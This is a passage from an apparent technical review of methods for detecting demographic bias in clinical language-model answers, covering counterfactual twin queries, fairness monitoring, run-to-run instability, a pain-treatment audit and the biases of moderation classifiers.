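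One in 504 is not a detection rate, because the 504 include puzzles that Llama 3.1 solved correctly, and correctly working out that Alice is a nurse is not biased. Even a wrong solution that makes her a nurse may be an ordinary mistake. The bias appears only when someone compares the number of mistakes across versions. The result therefore supports the single-answer argument more than it shows any particular weakness in Llama Guard 4.

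Neither of these tests used clinical answers. The closest test that did is in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, where guardrails read medical answers together with their context. Few of its test items concern ethics, though, and the faults in those are in the answers themselves. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* reports that small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail, blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions and wrongly blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical questions, respectively. Those results show that general guardrails can recognise dangerous requests in medical language, but the test didn't cover unequal care. No published study seems to have checked whether a guardrail classifier, reading single answers from a clinical model with a known disparity, could find the affected patients.

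### Stereotyped explanations behind an unchanged decision

A classifier that reads a model's explanations might catch bias that a flip rate misses. The model can recommend the same treatment to everyone and still explain it in a way that demeans some patients. The explanation can also do harm later, if a doctor who reads it comes to doubt the patient.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues compared the answers of six models with and without a prefix stating the patient's race and sex. The chosen answer changed in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons. GPT-4o mini, which judged the explanations, flagged stereotyping in 3,128. At least 2,031 of those flags must therefore concern comparisons in which the answer stayed the same. That is 47% of all the comparisons in which a flip rate would have found nothing.

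The two measures also rank the models differently. MedGemma changed its answers least often, but its explanations drew 3.7 stereotype flags per question, about twice the 1.8 for a DeepSeek model. A hospital that chose a model by its flip rate alone could therefore get more stereotyped explanations.

Many of the flags are doubtful, however. No clinician checked them, and 1,932 fell into a category called "Other". In one case, the test had added "A 45-year-old white male presents with" to a question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The model suggested a tumour, and GPT-4o mini flagged this as a possible stereotype about white men. The muddled question seems a much more likely cause of that answer. GPT-4o mini rated only 24 of the flags as clinically dangerous, and 2,549 as clinically misleading.

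Ghosh and colleagues examined explanations more directly in their pronoun test by measuring how similar GPT-4.1's reasoning remained when the pronouns changed. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on which pronouns they compared. They then sorted a sample of the less similar pairs by hand. In some pairs, the model reached the same diagnosis but gave most weight to a different symptom. In others, it changed the order of the next steps, left out a step, or moved from a firm tone to a passive one. The study doesn't report how much the reasoning varied when the pronouns stayed the same, so some of these shifts may have nothing to do with gender.

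The evidence only partly supports the reply, because both studies compared two explanations. GPT-4o mini saw the versions with and without race and sex side by side, while a guardrail in a running chatbot would see only one answer. Some stereotypes would be obvious without the comparison, such as a remark that patients of a certain ethnicity exaggerate pain. A passive tone or an omitted step usually wouldn't be obvious, because many good answers are brief or cautious. A classifier is therefore likely to catch openly stated stereotypes but miss most changes in emphasis.

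### Giving the detector more to work with

Each of three repairs adds some of the information that a single answer lacks.

#### The patient's record

The simplest fix is to show the classifier the patient's record along with the answer. It can then check whether the advice fits the patient, which should help it catch omissions and substandard care. The record may also reveal the patient's group. In the example of 2,000 patients, a classifier that knew the group could flag only the stay-at-home answers in group B, and 150 of those 550 flags, or 27%, would be correct. That is better than 16%, but the classifier still couldn't tell which 150 patients had been treated unfairly.

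This repair adds only one longer check per answer, so it takes fairly little compute to run. Training it takes more work, because clinicians have to label examples that include full records. Guardrails fine-tuned on invented patient profiles rejected most of the safe prescriptions for real patients in Boston, so realistic records seem essential.

A classifier that reads the record can itself become biased, because the record shows who the patient is. Researchers rarely check for this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies in which one language model judged another's medical output. Only 13 of them tested the judge for any kind of bias, and only one looked at race, gender or socioeconomic status.

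#### Twin queries

A hospital can instead give the live chatbot each case twice, once as written and once with a different patient identity, and compare the decisions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Unlike the other repairs, this directly tests what the chatbot would have told the same patient under another description.

Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGuard*, built a system of this type for classifiers that work on tables of data, such as those that predict reoffending. The system switches a person's protected attribute and runs the classifier again. If the yes-or-no decision stays the same, nothing happens. If it changes, the system generates several artificial people who are similar but have the other attribute, and calculates

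final score = ½ × (original score + average score of the artificial people)

If the original score is 0.44 and the average is 0.62, the final score is 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision changes from no to yes. This adjustment improved fairness by 31% and reduced accuracy by only 0.09%, compared with the unadjusted classifier.

This is harder to do with a chatbot. It answers in paragraphs, so the hospital has no score to average and would need another model to extract the decision from each answer. The hospital also has to change the patient's details convincingly. For the triage audit *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs by changing both the patient's gender and first name. They then tested the two changes separately on two models. One version changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another changed only the name, from Keisha to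 Aaliyah. Without such controls, an auditor can't tell whether a model responded to gender or to an unfamiliar name.

Real charts are messier than test cases and may mention a pregnancy, a prostate examination or a husband, so a program that changed only the patient's stated sex could produce an impossible record. Like any word swap, a twin query also misses bias triggered by other details in the chart.

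The cost depends on how many identities the hospital tries and how often it repeats each version. Repeats are necessary because a model may change its decision when nothing in the case has changed. In their tests for bias, Pan and colleagues ran each version five times and counted a change only if the majority answer shifted. With k alternative identities and n repeats, each patient requires

model runs = n × (k + 1)

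Checking a question against one alternative, with five repeats of each version, takes 10 runs. Checking it against four alternatives takes 25. A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would need 250,000 runs to check every question against four alternatives. Checking a random 5% of questions would take 12,500 runs, not much more than the 10,000 the chatbot already uses. That sample would be enough to measure the problem, but it would miss most of the affected patients.

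#### Monitoring by group

The fix that takes the least computing is to record every decision with the patient's group and track each group's rates over time. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that do this for demographic parity, equal opportunity and other measures. The monitor doesn't need access to the model. After each decision, it updates its estimate of the gap between groups and the margin of error.

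A hospital can choose between two kinds of margin of error. A pointwise margin is reliable at any single time chosen in advance, but staff who check the figures every day will eventually see a false alarm by chance. A uniform margin is reliable across all times at once, so staff can check as often as they like. Because it is wider, however, a real gap takes longer to show.

*FairMon* (2026) describes a tool with a visual interface for this kind of monitoring. The user writes a fairness condition, and the tool issues a warning as soon as incoming decisions violate it. Its developers connected it to an EU database of moderation decisions by large online platforms, which shows that it can follow a large live stream. The monitor in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) instead raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs.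 It needs no group labels but, like any test of individual fairness, it needs a measure of how similar two patients are.

Monitoring requires data from many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 170 patients in each group. For a gap between 60% and 57%, it would need about 4,200. These figures assume a single check at the end, so continuous monitoring would take more. The hospital must also know each patient's group and allow for real differences in illness between groups. Many patients never tell a chatbot which group they belong to.

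Even a clear result doesn't show which people were affected by the gap. In the example, monitoring would show that the chatbot refers group B less often, but only after the chatbot had advised those patients. The hospital could fix the chatbot for later patients and perhaps contact all 550 people in group B who were told to stay at home.

| Method | Extra work | Data it needs | What a flag identifies |
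|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the answer | One short check per answer | Labelled answers | Prejudiced, false or stereotyped text |
| Classifier that also reads the record | One longer check per answer | Records, and examples labelled by clinicians | Advice that doesn't fit the patient |
| Twin query, five runs per version | Nine more model runs per answer, plus a comparison | A believable copy of the case with another identity | A patient whose advice depends on their stated identity |
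| Monitoring by group | Extracting and storing each decision | Each patient's group, and ideally what happened to them | A gap between groups |

It would be sensible to run a low-compute classifier on every answer, monitor all decisions, and use twin queries on a sample or wherever the monitoring shows a gap. The classifier would then be relied on only for what it can plausibly detect.

### An experiment that could settle the question

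The disagreement is about whether the wording of an acceptable answer can show that the model would have decided differently for someone else. Researchers could test this fairly directly by taking a clinical model with a known disparity, running it on several thousand real cases without names, and using repeated twin queries to find the patients whose advice reliably changes with their stated identity.

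They would then collect 500 answers to affected patients and 500 to unaffected ones. All 1,000 answers should contain the same decision, such as advice to stay at home, and clinicians should have judged each one acceptable on its own. Both sets should also include the same share of patients from each group. Otherwise a classifier could succeed by guessing the patient's race from the text.

Each classifier would score all the answers. Its result would be the probability that it gives a randomly chosen affected answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 50% is chance. With 500 answers in each set, a classifier that had learned nothing useful would usually get a result between 46% and 54%. The researchers could repeat the test with the patient's record included to measure how much the record helps.

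Researchers testing whether a classifier can catch unequal care from one answer should use at least two models. They would train the first to refer one group less often without giving a reason. They would then know that the disparity was real, but training the model to hide its reasons would tilt the test towards finding that one answer is not enough. The second model should have a disparity that arose from ordinary training, because the wording of its answers might reveal more.

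Existing data are too small for this. Akhras and colleagues have only 84 pairs of palliative care answers, and their three physicians rarely agreed on which were biased and reported bias at significantly different rates. These differences are a reason to define the affected patients by twin queries rather than by physicians' opinions.

If classifiers scored close to 50% on the model with the natural disparity, hospitals would have little reason to use them against this kind of unequal care, even if they detect prejudice well. A score of 70% would be too low to justify blocking individual answers, but a hospital could use such a classifier to choose which answers to check with twin queries.

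## Whether a changed answer shows bias or chance

A twin query gives a chatbot the same case under two identities. If the advice differs, the cause may be the identity or chance. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can reverse a decision even when the case and the identity stay the same.

A model's instability floor is how often it changes its decision on an unchanged input. Suppose an audit finds that 12% of a model's decisions change when the patient's race changes. If 12% also change when the auditors rerun the same cases unaltered, race may have had no effect.

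### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model's answers differ when its input stays the same. They ran the tests in August and September 2026 with FairMedAgent, audit software released alongside their paper. They wrote 16 cases, each requiring six yes-or-no decisions, and ran each case ten times with the same patient description and instructions. Comparing every pair of runs gives 45 comparisons per decision, or 4,320 in total. The answers of the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

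The table shows the floor for each decision in four of the six models they tested.

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3, 4 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Phi-3 mini, 3.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2.2% | 0% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Any opioid | 2.5% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Referral | 7.5% | 0% | 33.1% | 44.4% |
| High urgency | 7.6% | 0% | 43.9% | 31.0% |
| Admission | 14.2% | 3.5% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
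| Caution about controlled substances | 17.9% | 10.4% | 14.9% | 18.1% |
| All six | 8.7% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 23.7% |

A 10% flip rate for high urgency would be unusual for Qwen3 but not for Llama 3.1. Model size doesn't predict how often answers flip by chance, since the two smallest models have the lowest and highest rates. An auditor therefore has to measure the chance rate for each model and each decision.

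The separate figures are rough because 16 cases is a small sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so a few borderline cases produced nearly all the disagreement. The high figure for controlled substances may also reflect the lack of criteria for caution.

A model's answers to individual cases can change between runs even when the totals stay steady. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the large *Nature Medicine* audit repeated 100 of its cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. But if ten patients gain a referral on the second run and ten others lose one, the total stays the same even though 20 decisions have changed.

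The obvious remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. Of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, three then stopped disagreeing with themselves, and the fourth, Phi-3 mini, disagreed with itself 89% less often. GPT-OSS 20B, which they rented through an online service, still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Online services process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the rounding in the calculations enough to change a word.

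Another remedy is to run each case five times and take the majority decision. This lowered the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (uncertainty range 18% to 64%). Voting helps little when the model is almost equally likely to make either decision.

Both remedies change the system under test, so an auditor should use them only if the hospital does. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of prescribing an opioid for one patient and a 49% chance for another. At ordinary settings it treats them almost equally, but at temperature 0 it always prescribes the opioid for the first patient and never for the second.

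### Why real bias barely raises the flip rate

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. For a yes-or-no decision, simple algebra shows why this doesn't work. Let p₀ be the probability that the model says yes with the original description of the patient, and p₁ the probability with the changed one. If the model runs once on each, its decisions differ when the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

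expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

Running the original description twice gives a floor of f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀), and running the changed one twice gives f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁). The average of the two floors is p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is the square of the difference between the probabilities. So

expected flip rate = (f₀ + f₁) / 2 + (p₁ − p₀)²

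Moderate bias barely raises the flip rate, because it adds only the square of the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of prescribing an opioid when the patient is White and a 50% chance when the same patient is Black. If each version were run twice, the two answers would differ by chance 48% of the time for the White patient and 50% for the Black patient, an average of 49%. The difference of 0.10 adds its square, 0.01, so the flip rate between the two versions is 50%. In an audit of 1,000 cases, chance could easily move the flip rate by that one percentage point.

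The bias is obvious once someone counts the changes in each direction.

| | Black version: opioid | Black version: no opioid |
|---|---|---|
| White version: opioid | 300 | 300 |
| White version: no opioid | 200 | 200 |

The decision changed in 500 cases. In 300 of them only the White version got the opioid, and in 200 only the Black version did. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 500 cases. If race had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 300 to 200 would happen in about one in 100,000 audits.

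An auditor who measures the floor for only one description can be misled further. If the probabilities were 60% and 70%, the flip rate would be 46%, which is lower than the 48% floor for the first description. Changing the race would then alter the answer less often than repeating the first description, even though the probabilities differ by ten points.

A flip rate alone, whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair or biased. Llama 3.1 changed its urgency decision in 43.9% of comparisons, about the same as the highest flip rate the EQUITRIAGE audit found when it changed patients' gender. EQUITRIAGE tested other models, so its result may still reflect a real effect of gender, but Bellibatlu and colleagues list it among the audits that reported no floor for comparison.

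Even if a model never changes its answer when the same case is rerun, a change after a patient detail is added may not show bias, because the model may react to any added words. In the audit of children's triage by Aljohani and colleagues, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model gave the same triage level on every rerun of an unchanged case. It still changed the level for 19% of children when a line was added giving their language as English, and for 26% when the line said they needed an interpreter. The direction of these changes is more informative than either figure. After the line about English, the model mostly rated cases as less urgent (14% down, 5% up), whereas after the line about an interpreter it mostly rated them as more urgent (9% down, 17% up).

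McNemar's test can miss bias that runs in opposite directions across cases, as when a model undertreats Black patients for back pain and overtreats them for migraine. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a model whose probabilities shifted by ten points in the same direction in every case. With one run per version, the test detected the shift in 15% of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 cases and 94% with 300. When half the cases shifted up and the other half down, it detected a difference in only 5% of audits, even with 300 cases.

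An auditor has to repeat each version of each case many times to find such a pattern. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of Chinese models, ran every version of its 19 cases 25 times. That is unusually thorough, but when a decision is near 50–50, its rate would still have to differ by about 28 percentage points between two versions of a single case to be distinguishable from chance.

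### The pain audit of November 2026

Young and Matthews used several of these safeguards to test whether language models repeat the racial and sex disparities in pain treatment. In their first study, four small open models assessed six patients with acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone or a migraine. Each case came in eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. The identity appeared either as a label, such as "Black woman", or only through a name, such as Lakisha Washington. Each model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller, and the researchers compared each answer with the model's own answer for a White man.

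This kind of test failed in an early trial because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which the models copied in 61% to 100% of answers. A model that copies a number isn't assessing the patient, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

The second study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning switched on. All 24 configurations answered the six cases, and 17 of them also answered the 50 clinician-written Q-Pain cases, which ask whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. The models gave 58,080 answers, of which 70 were unusable.

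Where possible, the researchers gave both versions of a case the same seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. This reduces chance differences, but it also makes the flip rate misleadingly low when compared with a floor measured with different seeds. In the first study, Gemma 3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of reruns with a new seed, but in only 5.7% of comparisons between labelled identities with the same seed. When both the identity and the seed differed, the decision changed in 19.3% of comparisons, so the identity added little or nothing to the model's ordinary variation. Across the second study, changing the identity typically raised the rate of changed answers by half a percentage point.

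#### What happens with 1,386 comparisons

An audit that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The second study found 25 significant differences in 1,386 comparisons, but up to about 69 could have looked significant even if identity had no effect.

Young and Matthews corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that an audit reports as significant. The method starts from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if identity had no effect. The method ranks them from the smallest up, and accepts the first k results if the k-th p-value is no larger than

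0.05 × k / 1,386

With 1,386 differences tested, a single result would need a p-value below 0.00004 to remain significant. The smallest in the study was about 0.0007, so none of the differences remained significant.

This result is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because 672 of the comparisons used only the six cases. The smallest p-value the test can produce with six cases is 2/64, or 0.031, so none of those comparisons could have passed. Leaving them out would not have changed the outcome for the other 714.

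The researchers also applied a milder correction separately to each set of seven comparisons for one model, outcome and type of cue. Six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. Three models rated Black patients' pain up to 0.17 points higher than a White man's. DeepSeek, one of the three, also offered them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often when its reasoning was on.

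#### How large a disparity the audit could have missed

A small study can miss a large disparity, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence of fairness. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point for pain ratings, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. All differences in pain ratings in both studies were within that margin.

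The table shows the results for the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases for each outcome.

| Outcome | Wider margin | Comparisons within it | Narrower margin | Comparisons within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 | 5 percentage points | 170 |
| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 222 | 5 percentage points | 118 |

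The evidence is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioids, where the relevant benchmark is the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency department described earlier. Most of the Q-Pain comparisons rule out a gap of that size, but the first study had six cases and couldn't rule out even differences of about 20 points.

The Q-Pain cases may also be too easy. The expert's answer in all 50 is to offer an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time. Bias that affects only borderline decisions would rarely show in such cases. Within each of the six cases, Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same pain rating, so its perfect equality on those ratings is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

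### Why other audits found disparities

Some of the disparities in earlier audits are unlikely to be due to chance. Levartovsky and colleagues corrected for multiple testing with the same method, and the higher odds of a mental health referral for unhoused, low-income and some transgender patients remained significant. Their 136,000 answers amount to one per model, question and version of a case. One answer is too few to identify which patients a model treated differently, but pooling 100 cases across ten models is enough to establish that the differences have a consistent direction.

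The difference in task probably explains more. A broken thigh bone calls for strong pain relief whoever the patient is, and in the pain audit the medical case accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in Q-Pain ratings. Stomach trouble with no clear cause leaves much more room for a patient's circumstances to affect the advice. The pain audit also didn't test housing or income, which produced some of the most consistent differences elsewhere.

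Newer models may be less biased about pain in particular. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated race-and-gender groups differently on Q-Pain, and the 2026 models showed no comparable pattern. But the age of the models can't explain every disagreement. *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024) found that race and sex made no difference to GPT-4's and Gemini's pain recommendations, and the gastroenterology audit found its disparities a year later.

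An audit can also miss bias in parts of the answer it doesn't analyse. In the palliative care study, GPT-4o's opioid recommendations were equal, but the advice it added for the dying Hispanic patient contained a stereotype. Young and Matthews asked for a rating, a choice of treatment and a one-sentence explanation, but didn't analyse the explanations, so their audit would have recorded that pair of answers as equal treatment.

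One large audit of pain treatment seems to contradict the smaller one. In *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, Leyfman summarises a preprint in which ten models made 3.4 million recommendations on 1,000 acute-pain cases. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for unhoused, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients, and also labelled these groups as high risk. For Black patients, the difference runs in the same direction as the six differences in the smaller audit and opposite to the usual human pattern. With millions of answers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so the two audits may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. However, more opioids aren't necessarily better care, especially for a patient the model labels as high risk.

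### Labels, names and dialect

Nearly all these audits signal a patient's identity in only one way, usually a label. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of signal affects the results. The researchers gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. A typical medical prompt described unexplained weight loss and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled the user's race with a label, a first name, an earlier conversation written by someone of that group, or a translation of the question into African American English.

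The cue affected the answers more than the user's race did. Under the same cue, a model's answers shifted from its no-cue answers in nearly the same way for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98. The shifts for the same group under different cues had a correlation of 0.66.

In eight of the nine combinations of the three models and three topics, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured. The same was true of gender. An audit that used only one cue would have produced a different result from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority result may be wrong, so these percentages measure inconsistency, not error.

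One reason is that models often don't infer the intended race. Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts.

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, guessed "Black" | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name, three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

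A test that uses names to indicate race can therefore find no bias simply because the model didn't connect the names with a race. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue and likewise found stronger bias with very explicit cues than with subtler ones. This fits the pain audit, where the small shift in favour of Black patients was weaker when only a name indicated race.

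But a model can also disadvantage people without identifying their race. A third model, OLMo 2, never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than either other model's did. A prompt's reading difficulty also helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. If patients get worse advice because of how they write, an audit that used only labels would miss it.

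A result can also depend on which name represents a group. In the first pain study, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than the White men's. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than those for one White male name, "Greg Baker", but only 0.01 points higher than those for the other, "Todd Walsh". If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model takes White men's pain less seriously. They didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be due to chance.

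### What an audit has to report

A credible audit report specifies the exact configuration tested, because settings can change the answers more than any measured effect of identity does. On the Q-Pain cases, the share of answers recommending the high dose for a patient labelled as a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on a local computer, so a hospital that runs the local copy can't rely on an audit of the online version.

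For each decision, the audit should report the floor under both descriptions of the patient and the number of changes in each direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the runs so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one group. The statistical test should count cases, not runs, since 50 runs of six cases still cover only six medical situations.

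The audit also needs a control that changes the text without changing anything relevant. In a pilot with four cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, while rerunning the original description changed 5 and mentioning eye colour changed 2. The pilot was too small to show anything about race, and the researchers later found that they had reworded one of the prompts by mistake.

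A test should present identity in several forms, use several names for each group, and report a separate result for each form. The best forms are those that will appear in the model's input when it is in use. These might be names, insurance and a need for an interpreter for a tool that reads charts, or dialect and spelling for a patient chatbot.

Readers also need to know how many comparisons the researchers made, including those that found nothing, and how they corrected for them. It is better to set the analysis plan before seeing any answers. Young and Matthews finalized their hypotheses only after the first study, and say that readers should treat the results as exploratory. They also disclose that one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses, although the data behind it hadn't changed, because the test used random numbers. They then made the calculation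 more precise.

Finally, auditors who find no disparity have to state how large a disparity they could have missed. For a model about as stable as Claude Haiku 4.5, running 300 cases once under each of two identities would probably detect a consistent ten-point gap. That takes 600 runs, plus some repeats to measure how often answers change by chance. Cost is rarely a good reason to do fewer, at least for short questions. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 answers from online services.

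## Whether a learned detector can be trusted to judge another model

Auditors usually need a model to read thousands of free-text answers, as do hospitals that want to check every answer before a patient sees it. But this detector also learned from people's writing and labels, so it may judge text about some groups more harshly than text about others, or miss the same errors as the chatbot it checks.

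### Moderation services and the groups they over-flag

Achara and Chhabra audited four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Clarifai, and Google's Perspective and Cloud Natural Language. For each trait, they compared how often each service flagged comments about the majority group, such as heterosexual people, with how often it flagged comments about everyone else.

OpenAI's service had a gap of 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Among comments that mentioned both ethnicity and gender, the ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points while the gender gap halved. A service can therefore look fairly even on each trait separately but be less even for people who belong to two of the groups.

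These gaps measure demographic parity, so they don't show how often a service is wrong. Google's Cloud Natural Language had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services, and a service that flagged every comment would have no gap.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) comes closer to answering the question by counting errors. The commercial services it tested flagged too many harmless comments about Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed much of the hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people. The services relied heavily on identity words, and Google's flagged even plain descriptions of a group.

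Achara and Chhabra also tested whether small changes in wording affect which comments get flagged. When GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the comments, the share that OpenAI's service flagged changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the set of comments. For Clarifai, the change was 5 to 13 points. Most of the comments that changed went from flagged to passed. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the comments it had previously flagged in a set of political comments from Reddit.

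Some rewrites removed the offence, for example by turning "crap" into "low-quality products". But when the researchers read rewritten versions of 100 harmful Reddit comments, they judged 84 still harmful. This is worrying for health chatbots, which write politely by default. The audit used older versions of the services, so the exact figures may have changed.

### Dialect and language

Toxicity filters have a longer record of misjudging African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers generally flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. In the same year, Sap and colleagues found that models were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive (summarised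 in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). The labels were part of the cause, since annotators called fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect.

Developers can reduce this bias with adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from relying on a chosen feature. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used it to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on that dialect, with little loss of accuracy at finding hate speech.

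The problem persists in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American English than for mainstream English, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text.

Patients who write in other languages may fare even worse. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent guardrail models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling hateful text from similar-looking harmless text. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a vendor in this field, though they tested only open systems on public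 data.

### Google's ensemble

A hospital that rents a moderation service can't retrain it, but may be able to correct its scores. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google method for doing this. Three existing classifiers score each text, producing 34 numbers. A small additional model, made of many decision trees, combines these into four scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

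Two measures of fairness guide the training. Neither depends on a threshold, so an improvement should carry over wherever a customer later sets one. The first, average counterfactual variance, uses sets of texts that differ only in the group they name:

average counterfactual variance = (1 / N) × Σ Var(scores in set i)

N is the number of sets. For example, the uncorrected model gave a hate score of 0.39 to a prompt asking for a funny social media post celebrating Jewish culture, but only 0.02 to the same prompt about Catholic culture, a variance of 0.034. After correction, the scores were 0.01 and 0.00, and the variance was almost zero.

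This measure has a loophole, because a model that scored every text 0.5 would have no variance. The other measure, the sliced average, closes this loophole. It is the model's average score for texts about one group, calculated separately for safe and unsafe texts. A high average on safe texts shows that the model is too harsh on that group, and a low average on unsafe texts shows that it protects the group poorly.

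The researchers first added copies of each training text, with other groups named in the copies. They then drew more training examples from the groups that the uncorrected model had treated worst. Average counterfactual variance fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. Accuracy on the original test, averaged over all thresholds, fell by only 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence.

The 66% fall in variance is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because variance is a squared quantity and the typical difference between scores fell by only about 42%. The method also depends on the underlying classifiers, and would work poorly if all their useful scores were biased in the same way.

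Using the method in medicine would take further work. Google's test covered race, religion, gender identity and sexual orientation, but not disability, age or body weight. The researchers also assumed that changing the group named in a text shouldn't change its score. They removed 43 of the roughly 16,000 texts because this was false for them, such as a request for an LGBTQ+ bar that became a request for a "straight bar". Medical text would contain many more exceptions. Advice to take isotretinoin, for example, should get a different score if the patient is pregnant.

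### Whose judgement the labels record

Most of the detectors' accuracy figures measure agreement with labels, which reflect the views of whoever supplied them. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate insults against Black people as less toxic, and tweets in African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. Medical labels also vary. Physicians, equity experts and members of the public reported bias in Med-PaLM 2's answers at very different rates.

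Agreement with labels doesn't prove that a detector works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers belittle the patient, but the clinicians who label them notice only 60. A classifier that copied the clinicians perfectly would have an F1 score of 1, although it missed 40 biased answers. A classifier that flagged exactly the right 100 would score 0.75, because the 40 answers the clinicians missed would count as false alarms, so a hospital that chose by F1 would pick the worse classifier.

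The same effect complicates attempts to make classifiers fairer. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, a classifier that stops flagging those tweets will seem to lose accuracy. This may explain some of the small loss that Xia and colleagues reported.

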